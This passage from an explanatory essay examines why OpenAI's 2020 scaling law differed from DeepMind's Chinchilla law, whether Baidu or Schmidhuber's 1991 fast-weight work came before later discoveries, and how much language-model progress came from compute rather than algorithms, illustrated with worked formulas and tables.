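The comparison was imperfect because the team had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and how it split text into tokens. A model that reads four times as much text is also more likely to have seen some of the test material. A smaller experiment avoided some of these problems. With 10²¹ FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to DeepMind's recommended size, beat one of 4.7 billion, close to OpenAI's.

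DeepMind's formula has the same form as Rosenfeld and colleagues' and shows what went wrong with Gopher. With the constants as Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, quote them, it is approximately

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.339 + 411/D^0.285

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. For Gopher, the limited number of parameters adds about 0.05 to the loss and the limited data adds 0.22, so Gopher had too little training text for its number of parameters. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.14, and the total loss falls from about 1.97 to 1.92.

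These constants were slightly wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and challenged both the fitted constants and their narrow margins of error. With the corrected constants, Gopher's data term is 0.13 instead of 0.22, still well over twice its parameter term. The third estimate of the exponent also rises from 0.46 to 0.51, in line with the other two.

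Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues then found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the recommended ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. The formula may still change. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with the way OpenAI's joint law links parameters and data. Its formula fits one large collection of training runs more closely than DeepMind's.

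### Why OpenAI's rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which improves the final result. OpenAI had scheduled the rate for about 130 billion tokens in every run, and had used losses from partway through, when the rate was still high, as the results of shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made training on less data look worse than it was.

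That explanation was reasonable but accounted for little of the error. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated OpenAI's experiment as closely as they could and corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for parameters after each change, on one of their two text datasets.

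| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, recreated | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 after a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed in each step.)

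The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count misses about 10 percent of the compute for the larger models in the experiment, but about 90 percent for the smallest. This made the small models seem much smaller and less compute-intensive than they were. Because the undercount shrank as the models grew, the best model size seemed to rise faster than it really did.

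OpenAI's learning-rate warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. A small model on a small budget should have finished training before then, but had to continue until the warm-up was over. This made small models seem to need a lot of data, so the need for data appeared to grow slowly as models got larger. The large batches distorted the results in a similar way, because they left small models only a few hundred steps to learn.

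Pearce and Song mostly reached the same answer with algebra. They started from DeepMind's formula and left out the embedding parameters, as OpenAI had. These parameters form a table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In a model with 10 million other parameters, the table adds another 10 million. When Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes, the exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73, although DeepMind's formula gives about 0.5. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with the table included and 0.74 without it.

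They concluded that the main cause was how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters in small models, leaving out the embedding parameters because the curves looked cleaner without them. Porian and colleagues also needed the warm-up and the tuning to explain the discrepancy. Their evidence is stronger, because their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute and came close to both OpenAI's raw and corrected exponents. Both later teams agree that the problem came from the small models and that lowering the learning rate was not the main issue.

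OpenAI predicted the benefit of more compute roughly correctly, but it was wrong about how to divide that compute between model size and training data. Porian and colleagues found that two of OpenAI's errors nearly cancelled. The small models had a higher loss than they should have had, but they also used more compute than OpenAI had counted, so the curve of loss against compute was nearly correct.

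### Whether Baidu came before OpenAI

Baidu was the first to find power laws in language models, but Bell Labs had found other scaling laws at least 24 years earlier. Hestness and colleagues published the Baidu results in December 2017, more than two years before Kaplan and colleagues, who cited the Baidu work as "perhaps the closest to ours". In late 2024, people discussing AI online revived the argument that Baidu had found scaling laws first, and a news story, *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, took it up.

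Dario Amodei's recollections of his speech experiments at Baidu, which began in 2014, would put the company's observations even earlier. A 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser, supports part of his account. He and his colleagues trained a model of 68 million parameters on different amounts of speech, and Hestness and colleagues describe the improvement with more data as a power law. This confirms the effect of data but doesn't establish a law for model size or compute. The paper also doesn't show how much of the finding was Amodei's, since his name comes first in an alphabetical list.

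OpenAI's work was also not an independent discovery in Merton's sense, since its researchers knew of Baidu's. Amodei gave guidance throughout the OpenAI study. Rewon Child, who helped write its transformer code, had worked with Hestness, and Patent Leaderboard's *Joel Hestness*, a listing of Hestness's patents, shows the two as co-inventors of a Baidu patent. The case that OpenAI's work was independent of Rosenfeld and colleagues' is stronger. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had finished before Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper appeared, though they published four months after it and gave no evidence of the earlier date.

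OpenAI added substantially to Baidu's work. Its researchers fitted a law for compute directly, used transformers, and covered a far wider range of sizes. Baidu had asked which model was best for a fixed amount of data, while OpenAI also asked how to use a fixed compute budget, which a company has to decide before a large training run.

Still, Baidu's results were closer to the answer than OpenAI's. If Baidu's word models had kept growing at the measured rate, parameters would have grown as C^0.41 and data as C^0.59, whereas OpenAI's exponents were 0.73 and 0.27 and DeepMind's were equal. Kaplan and colleagues noted that Baidu had found data growing faster than model size, while they found the opposite. Because the two teams were answering different questions, Baidu's closer figure may be partly luck.

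Baidu was slower to act, though its finding was public. A 2018 blog review with the same title as Baidu's paper, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, called it "a really wonderful study" that could even affect some companies' strategies. Baidu also patented a method, "Predicting deep learning scaling", in the US, where the patent was granted in February 2023. It did not announce a language model larger than GPT-3 until ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters, in December 2021. The exponents Baidu had measured may help to explain the delay, since they made language look expensive to improve.

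OpenAI used its scaling laws within months to help choose the size of GPT-3, so the mistake in the laws affected the model's design. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated that a model of that size should train on at least 3.7 trillion tokens, not the 300 billion used for GPT-3. Other developers copied GPT-3's proportions of parameters to text, and within two years Microsoft and NVIDIA had trained a model with three times as many parameters on slightly less text.

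## Whether the transformer dates from 1991, 2014 or 2017

OpenAI's and DeepMind's scaling laws describe the transformer, and researchers argue about who invented that too. The transformer is usually credited to eight Google researchers in 2017, but Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already used attention for translation in 2014. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter, says he published the first kind of transformer in Munich in March 1991.

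### Schmidhuber's claim

Schmidhuber has argued his case for years on the website of IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute. In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2019) wrote that his group at the Technical University of Munich published many of the basic ideas of modern AI within twelve months in 1990 and 1991. He revised the essay in 2025 and 2026, and it now has a section called "Unnormalized Linear Transformers (1991)". In *Munich 1991*, published in June 2026, Ha and Schmidhuber (2026) dated "the first kind of Transformer" to 26 March 1991. David Ha, of the company Sakana AI, wrote in the preface that "virtually every core building block" of systems like ChatGPT came from the Munich laboratory within a few months.

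The 26 March document is a technical report about fast weights. An ordinary network's weights (its parameters) stay fixed after training. In Schmidhuber's scheme, a "slow" network reads the input and changes the weights of a second, "fast" network at every step, so the fast weights act as a short-term memory. Training adjusts only the slow network, which learns what to store.

*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991), a conference paper on the same method, describes two ways for the slow network to change the fast network's weights. In the first, the slow network has one output for every fast weight, which would require a million outputs for a fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. In the second, it has one output for each of the fast network's inputs and outputs, or 2,000 in all. Each weight then changes by the product of the two numbers for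 the units it connects, and the table of these products is called an outer product. Schmidhuber called the two lists of numbers FROM and TO, and they correspond to the transformer's keys and values.

### Attention without the softmax

Write k for the key at each step, v for the value, q for the query and W for the table of fast weights, which starts at zero. In its simplest form the method is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

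yₜ = Wₜqₜ

The first line adds the outer product of the new value and key to the weights. The second multiplies the weights by the query to get the output, y. Since W is the sum of all the outer products so far, the output is also

yₜ = v₁(k₁·qₜ) + v₂(k₂·qₜ) + … + vₜ(kₜ·qₜ)

where k·q is the score of a key against a query, calculated as in the transformer. This is the transformer's attention formula without the softmax and the division by √d.

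Here is the calculation for "river bank", with made-up lists of two numbers. "River" has the key (1, 0) and the value (10, 0). "Bank" has the key (0, 1), the value (4, 4) and the query (2, 1).

After "river", the rows of W are (10, 0) and (0, 0). "Bank" adds (0, 4) to each row, so they become (10, 4) and (0, 4). Multiplying W by the query gives 10×2 + 4×1 = 24 and 0×2 + 4×1 = 4, so the output is (24, 4).

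Attention gives the same result without building W. The query's score is 2 against the key for "river" and 1 against the key for "bank", so the weighted sum of the values is 2×(10, 0) + 1×(4, 4) = (24, 4).

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed this equivalence in general in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). Other researchers had recently proposed "linear" transformers, which drop or replace the softmax to save computation. The paper found that the attention in these models was formally the same as the outer-product method of the early 1990s. Schmidhuber had a stake in the result, but anyone can check the algebra.

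Eight months before the transformer paper, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had also published a similar result in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba et al., 2016). They added fast weights to a recurrent network and observed that this was "exactly equivalent" to attending to its past states, with older states fading. One list of numbers served as key, value and query. In their test, the network read a string of letters and digits and had to recall which digit had followed a given letter. With 20 recurrent units, the fast-weight network got 1.8 percent wrong and an LSTM got 60.8 percent wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors.

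### What the softmax adds

Softmax would have turned the scores of 2 and 1 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, for an output of about (8.4, 1.1). Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so the output stays within the range of the values however long the text is. Without softmax, the output tends to grow as more words match the query, which is why Schmidhuber calls his version "unnormalized".

Softmax also makes it easier to retrieve one memory among many. Suppose a third word has the key (1, 1) and the value (0, 6). Without softmax, a query that retrieves only the value of "river" would have to score 1 against its key, (1, 0), and zero against (0, 1) and (1, 1). Only the query (1, 0) meets the first two conditions, and it scores 1 against the third key, so no such query exists. With softmax, the query (10, −5) scores 10, −5 and 5 against the three keys and puts 99.3 percent of the weight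 on "river".

Any fast-weight memory with keys of d numbers can hold at most d items that don't interfere with one another. Schlag and his colleagues pointed out that the recent linear transformers had a limit of this kind, so in proving the two designs equivalent they also identified a weakness in both.

In return, the memory never grows. With lists of 64 numbers, W always holds 4,096 numbers, while ordinary attention must keep the key and value of every earlier word, or 128,000 numbers for a passage of 1,000 words. Ha and Schmidhuber stress this advantage, since computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Irie and Gershman (2025) note in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that practical transformers need a maximum text length and discard whatever falls outside it.

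### What the 1991 experiments tested

The simple formulas above make the 1991 system look slightly closer to linear attention than it was. Schmidhuber allowed any smooth rule for combining the old weight with the change, including plain addition. In his experiments, however, he put the sum through a steep S-shaped function that kept each weight between 0 and 1. With the setting he reported, a weight of 0.6 that receives no further change moves to 0.73 at the next step and then to 0.91, while a weight of 0.4 falls to 0.27 and then to 0.09. The weights therefore behaved like switches and did not keep the running sum that makes the method equivalent to linear attention.

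Klaus Bergner, a student, ran two experiments. In one, a network with three inputs, one output and no hidden units received a stream of events called A, B and C and had to turn its output on at the first B after the latest A. It learned the task in 300 steps when the slow network set each weight directly, and in 800 with the outer-product rule. On a network this small, the rule didn't even save outputs, because the slow network needed four instead of three.

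In the other experiment, the network had to remember which of three spaces a driver had parked a car in, despite random distracting inputs. It learned this within 6,000 steps, but with weights set directly rather than by the outer-product rule. The paper therefore reports only one task that used this rule, which is the basis of the claim to the transformer.

These tests showed that a network could learn what to store in its fast weights and keep it for an unpredictable length of time, but they could not have shown that the method would work on language.

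The table compares the 1991 system with the two later ones.

| | 1991, Munich | 2014, Montreal | 2017, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a stored item gets its weight | key times query | a small network scores each item, then softmax | key times query, then softmax |
| What the network attends to | its earlier inputs | the sentence it is translating | that sentence and its own words |
| Attention heads | one | one | eight per layer |
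| Attention layers | one | one, between two recurrent networks | stacked, six in each half |
| Training on all positions in parallel | no | no | yes |
| Test | three kinds of event; three parking spaces | English to French | English to German and French |

Schmidhuber therefore had the arithmetic of a possible attention layer in 1991, but not a transformer. He can call his 1991 work "the first kind of Transformer" only because researchers around 2020 gave the name "linear transformer" to networks that use this kind of attention layer and take the rest of their design from the 2017 transformer.

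Lack of computing power explains the tiny experiments, since Schmidhuber could not have trained a large language model in 1991 whatever he had invented. It is a weaker explanation for the absence of softmax and multiple heads, which someone could have tried on a toy problem.

### Precursors of the 1991 network

Schmidhuber's network had precursors. Ba and colleagues trace storing patterns in a network's weights to research from the late 1960s and 1970s. The networks John Hopfield described in 1982 stored patterns this way, using an outer-product rule. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut proposed fast weights for temporary memory. They credited Christoph von der Malsburg and Jerome Feldman with showing, in 1981 and 1982, that fast-changing weights could bind several properties into a whole.

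Schmidhuber also cited von der Malsburg, and wrote that his equation for changing the weights was "essentially identical" to one that Knut Möller and Sebastian Thrun had published in 1990. His own contribution was an exact way to train the slow network by gradient descent when inputs and outputs change over time. That was a real invention, because it let the network learn what to store. But if the transformer dates from 1991 because an important part of it existed then, it is hard to rule out an even earlier date on the same grounds.

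### Attention for translation in 2014

Translation networks of the time read a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list, so they did badly on long sentences. The Montreal group tried to fix this in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) by keeping a separate list for every source word and letting the network look back at all of them.

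Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and their states at each word together form the list for that word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder compares its current state, s, with every source word's list, h:

score = vᵀ tanh(W s + U h)

Here W, U and v are learned parameters, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The decoder receives an average of the source lists, weighted by the softmax of these scores. The transformer later replaced this small scoring network with a multiplication of query and key, which chips can do faster.

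The group trained its networks on 348 million words of parallel text. On English to French, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, a conventional system built on phrase tables, scored 33.3, partly because the networks' vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the longer-trained network scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6, even though Moses had used another 418 million words of text.

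The improvement was largest on long sentences, as the group had expected. Without attention, scores fell sharply as sentences got longer, while the best attention network showed no decline even at 50 words or more. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients, based on "his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network without attention translated this phrase as "based on his state of health", while the attention network translated the whole sentence correctly.

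The 2014 network was still far from a transformer because it used attention only to connect the translation to the source sentence. It processed each sentence with recurrent networks, so training had to go through the sentence word by word. Bahdanau and colleagues warned that scoring every source word for every translated word might limit the method on other tasks, although this posed little difficulty for sentences of 15 to 40 words.

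### How the Montreal group got the idea

In late 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that the 2017 paper gets about a hundred times as much attention as the 2014 one. He then published Bahdanau's account of how the idea arose, which Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* quotes at length.

Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's laboratory and wanted to avoid the fixed-length list. He first thought of moving one cursor through the source sentence and another through the translation, an idea he took from work by Alex Graves. That was too complicated to finish during the internship, so he tried moving both cursors together, which worked but was inelegant. Then he remembered the translation exercises in his school English lessons, in which the eye moves back and forth between the two texts, and decided to let the network learn where to look. He wrote the search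 as a softmax followed by a weighted average. He called the network RNNsearch, and Bengio suggested the word "attention" in one of the last drafts.

Cho also credits Bahdanau with the idea in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026). He says they both came in one morning with a proposal, and Bahdanau went first. About halfway through, Cho could tell it would work, and he never mentioned his own, which he now calls primitive. Bahdanau had it running within three or four days. Cho's account is better evidence than most recollections because he gives up credit he could have shared. He credits Bengio with choosing machine translation as the problem.

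The Montreal group was also competing with Ilya Sutskever's team at Google, which had a similar translation network without attention. Sutskever's team trained its network on eight graphics chips, while the Montreal group used one. Cho recalls that his group could not win by adding data or compute, so it needed a better algorithm.

Others were working on related ideas. In 2013 Graves had built a network that generated handwriting and learned which part of the text to look at, but its focus could only move forwards. Bahdanau and colleagues cited this work and explained why translation needs more freedom. To turn "European Economic Area" into French, the network has to start with the last word. Neural Turing Machines and Memory Networks, two 2014 designs that let a network use a separate memory, were also similar. Bahdanau told Karpathy that neither had influenced the Montreal group, and that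 attention was bound to come once graphics chips were fast enough. If he is right, attention was a multiple discovery in Merton's sense.

Bahdanau and Bengio recall the earlier influences differently. Bahdanau said that the idea did not come from cognitive science. Bengio told Turing Post that the group knew of work on attention in vision, including a 2010 paper by Hugo Larochelle and Hinton, and that researchers in cognitive science and neuroscience had explored attention much earlier. Both accounts can be right, since a supervisor may know of work that an intern has not read.

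### The replies to Schmidhuber

Schmidhuber replied to Karpathy's post immediately. According to Turing Post, he claimed that attention first appeared in his 1992 paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, the journal version of the fast-weight work, but the word is not in that paper. His 1993 paper, which extended the method to recurrent networks and referred to learned "internal spotlights of attention", supports his claim better. A dispute over the word does not settle who invented the mechanism.

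Some critics reject Schmidhuber's priority claims in general. Wikipedia's article *Jürgen Schmidhuber* quotes Yann LeCun as saying that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve". LeCun's remark was not about the transformer, and it doesn't address the algebra.

Turing Post objected more specifically that Schmidhuber "didn't make it work" and that no evidence shows he influenced the 2014 paper. The first objection is too harsh, since the method worked on its toy tasks, but the second seems correct. The article also reports that Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, recommended the 1992 paper as an early approach "fundamentally similar to modern transformers."

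The best argument against giving Schmidhuber much credit is that his report lacked influence. When people solve a problem without reading an old paper, and someone notices the resemblance only later, the paper did not contribute to the solution. Bahdanau would still have thought of his school exercises if Schmidhuber had never written his report. A precursor that nobody used therefore earns less credit than one that later researchers built on.

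Schmidhuber answers with a citation rule that does not mention influence. The inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and whoever popularizes it should get credit only for popularizing it. Under this rule, researchers who rediscover a method in good faith have done nothing wrong, but they should cite the earlier work once they learn of it. This is close to ordinary scientific practice, and it protects little-known inventors from the Matthew effect. But the rule applies only if the earlier and later inventions are the same, and the softmax attention of 2014 and 2017 differs from the 1991 method.

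Fast-weight research was not entirely forgotten, either. In 2016 Ba and colleagues cited Schmidhuber's 1993 paper to say that such a system could be trained end to end, but added that he had not implemented the kind of recursion they had in mind. Hinton, one of Ba's co-authors, was then at Google Brain, where several of the transformer's inventors worked. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) cites Schmidhuber's work on the LSTM but none of the fast-weight papers, and no one has shown that its authors drew on them.

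Andreas Maier gave perhaps the fairest assessment in *Five Months in Munich* (2026), a few days after Ha and Schmidhuber's report. He accepted that the mechanism of unnormalised linear attention existed in the early 1990s and thought researchers should cite it. But he credited the 2017 team with combining scaled attention, multiple heads, position information, normalisation, a training recipe and calculations that suit the hardware into a design that worked on real text. He rejected both the view that transformers were "simply invented in 1991" and the view that the 1991 work was only a vague precursor.

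Maier is slightly generous to Schmidhuber when he says that later researchers changed the terminology and surrounding design more than the core computation. This is true of linear transformers but less true of GPT-3 and its successors, which use softmax. The example with three keys shows that softmax can retrieve things the linear version cannot.

### Which standard gives which date

The transformer as a complete network dates from 2017. Nobody before then had combined stacked attention layers, multiple heads and parallel training. The date is also 2017 if credit goes to the design that people later scaled up.

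The transformer's attention mechanism dates from 2014 if priority requires softmax weights and a demonstration on a real task. The same date holds if priority depends on influence, because the Google team knew Bahdanau's 2014 paper and set out to remove the recurrent networks around the mechanism. Bahdanau said that he "did not have the foresight" to make attention the core operation of a network, so his paper has no good claim to the whole design.

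The transformer dates from 1991 if priority belongs to whoever first published a trainable method with the arithmetic of linear attention. By that standard, Schmidhuber deserves a citation in any paper on linear transformers, even if its authors learned nothing from him. Irie and Gershman show that many recent alternatives to the transformer are fast-weight networks with different rules for updating the memory, so his work may become more important if such designs spread.

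## How much of the progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

How much credit the transformer's inventors deserve depends on how much better it was than existing architectures. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure this, along with the effect of the many smaller improvements in training. In most of their estimates, compute accounts for the larger share of the progress. But in the most detailed experiment, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute. Compute and algorithms therefore increased each other's effect, and there is no single correct way to divide the progress between them.

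### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old algorithm reaches some loss with compute C, and a new one reaches it with a smaller amount, C′, the compute-equivalent gain is

f(C) = C / C′

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines "algorithm" broadly to include the network design, the optimiser and how compute is divided between parameters and text.

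Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published early measurements of algorithmic progress in 2020. They found that by 2019 an image classifier could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, and that a transformer could match a 2014 translation network with 61 times less.

The efficiency gain from a better algorithm may depend on the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of compute, C. People usually quote the gain as a single number, which assumes it is the same at every scale. A method whose gain changes with compute is called a scale-dependent innovation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

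### An estimate from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. Retraining every historical model would have been impractical, so they collected published results for more than 400 models on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. About 231 of these came with the figures they needed. They then added the calendar to DeepMind's scaling law:

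L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model was published, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b measure how fast each part of the loss shrinks over time when parameters (N) and data (D) stay the same. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the difference counts as an improvement in algorithms in this formula.

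By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and calculated an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure that later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Together, these gains amount to a 22-billion-fold increase, and compute accounts for 58 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

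They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Compute's share ranged from 60 to 95 percent, depending on which models they compared. Larger models and more text accounted for 59 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, and 89 percent of the improvement from that LSTM to GPT-3.

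The estimated gain from the transformer itself was 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 46. A gain of 7.2 equals nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation. They had not seen even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data, though nobody in 2014 had trained a model large enough for such a comparison. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text, because cleaner text lets a model learn more from the same number of tokens.

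Whitfill (2025) raised a further problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers choose how much data to use, and their choice may depend on how good their methods are. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, a regression attributes to data some of the progress that came from algorithms. The error could run the other way if, for instance, researchers tend to publish small models only when the method is unusually good.

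Controlled experiments, in which the algorithm stays fixed while the data varies, don't have this problem. Whitfill compared the regression with such experiments and found that the regression's exponent for data, about 0.04, looked far too low. Calculating the rate of algorithmic progress involves dividing by this exponent, so an exponent that is too low makes progress look too fast. As a first pass, he estimated that the regression overstates the rate by a factor of about nine.

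Whitfill was correcting a rate of exponential growth. Dividing that rate by nine means taking the ninth root of the total gain, which would reduce 22,000 to about three. Gundlach and colleagues instead read him as cutting the estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, which would leave a gain of a few thousand. A gain of three is too low, because the transformer alone saved more than that in direct tests, so the bias is probably real but much less than ninefold.

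### Removing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach and six colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to reconstruct the gain from algorithms by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the normalisation, how the network marks word positions, and the function applied to each unit's output. The newer normalisation and optimiser reduced the compute needed the most, but each by less than a factor of two. The common learning-rate schedules were nearly interchangeable.

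Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain. When the team compared an LSTM directly with the full modern transformer, the gain was only 7.9-fold. The improvements evidently overlap when combined, so multiplying published gains will overstate the total.

The team included generous estimates, taken from other people's work, of the gains from mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even so, the total gain at this small scale was about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain.

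The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss as an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. The remaining loss fell with training compute C as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and as C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Undoing the main changes to the transformer since 2017 changed its exponent only slightly, to −0.089. Baidu had found in 2017 that two different recurrent networks had the same slope as each other, but the transformer's slope is steeper than the LSTM's.

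| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, as a multiple of a transformer's |
|---|---|
| A loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| A loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 |
| Compute typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352 |

The last figure is a long extrapolation, and it assumes that developers divided compute between parameters and text by OpenAI's rule of 2020.

Judging Gwern's suggestion that recurrent networks would have worked too requires this kind of comparison. With these exponents, whenever a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's has to grow about 24-fold to match the improvement. If developers had only had LSTMs and had increased compute at the same pace, five years of progress with transformers would have taken about seven. The delay would have grown as progress continued. This estimate also leaves out the cost of the chips that an LSTM leaves idle.

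### Where the 3,360-fold gain comes from

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 levels of compute and could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. They attribute 88 percent of it to replacing LSTMs with transformers and replacing OpenAI's rule for dividing compute with DeepMind's.

That percentage makes sense only in logarithms, because the gains of 352 and 3.7 multiply, and taking logarithms turns their product into a sum.

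| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two logarithms add up to 3.12, which is 88 percent of 3.53. The "smaller changes" account for only the other 12 percent, but without them the gain would be about 1,300 instead of 3,360, so developers would need 2.6 times as much compute for every model.

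The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data or many minor, untested innovations might explain the difference, but the extrapolation could also be wrong. The largest transformer in the scaling experiment had 29 million parameters, a quarter of GPT-1's, and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the usual 6 × N × D rule. The compute of 2023 was some 65,000 times greater. When the team changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent either way, holding the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The experiment is therefore compatible with Ho and colleagues' estimate and also with one 45 times lower.

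The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better training recipe might narrow the gap. Their LSTM learned from effects reaching back at most 32 tokens, which probably hurt its performance. But the short passages favored the LSTM, because they were only 128 tokens long and LSTMs are weakest on long passages.

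I would trust the direction of their result more than its size.

### Differences between companies since 2022

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also at MIT, looked at a more recent period and at test scores instead of loss. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fitted the equation

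ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + company + remainder

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The 0.79 means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

The other terms can be converted into compute by dividing them by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. Models from the last nine months of the data had a period effect of 0.69 compared with those from the first year, which means that progress shared by all developers had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 7.5. That is slightly faster than Ho and colleagues' halving every eight months. But the effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, so all of the estimated gain came early. Among the ten major developers alone, the effect was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

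Differences between companies were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too uncertain to distinguish them from small developers. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for company and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

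Some of this apparent skill may be uncounted compute. The smallest model from a major developer to pass 15 percent on the test was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, whose listed compute is a fiftieth of that of the first model to do so. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. The listed figure is about enough to train four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, so it appears to cover the retraining but not the training of the larger model.

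Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, which scored 30.2 percent, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last, which scored 84.6 percent. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, progress shared across companies added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models, which subtracted 1.3.

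The compute figure for GPT-4.5 looks too high. OpenAI has not published one, and Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch's list. If GPT-4.5 took as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still by far the largest. Compute also dominated when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any models whose compute figures came from that source.

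Their main results rest on a single test, though a second one, on competition mathematics, gave similar results. They also left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. Including these models made progress at the frontier appear somewhat less dependent on compute.

### Why percentages mislead

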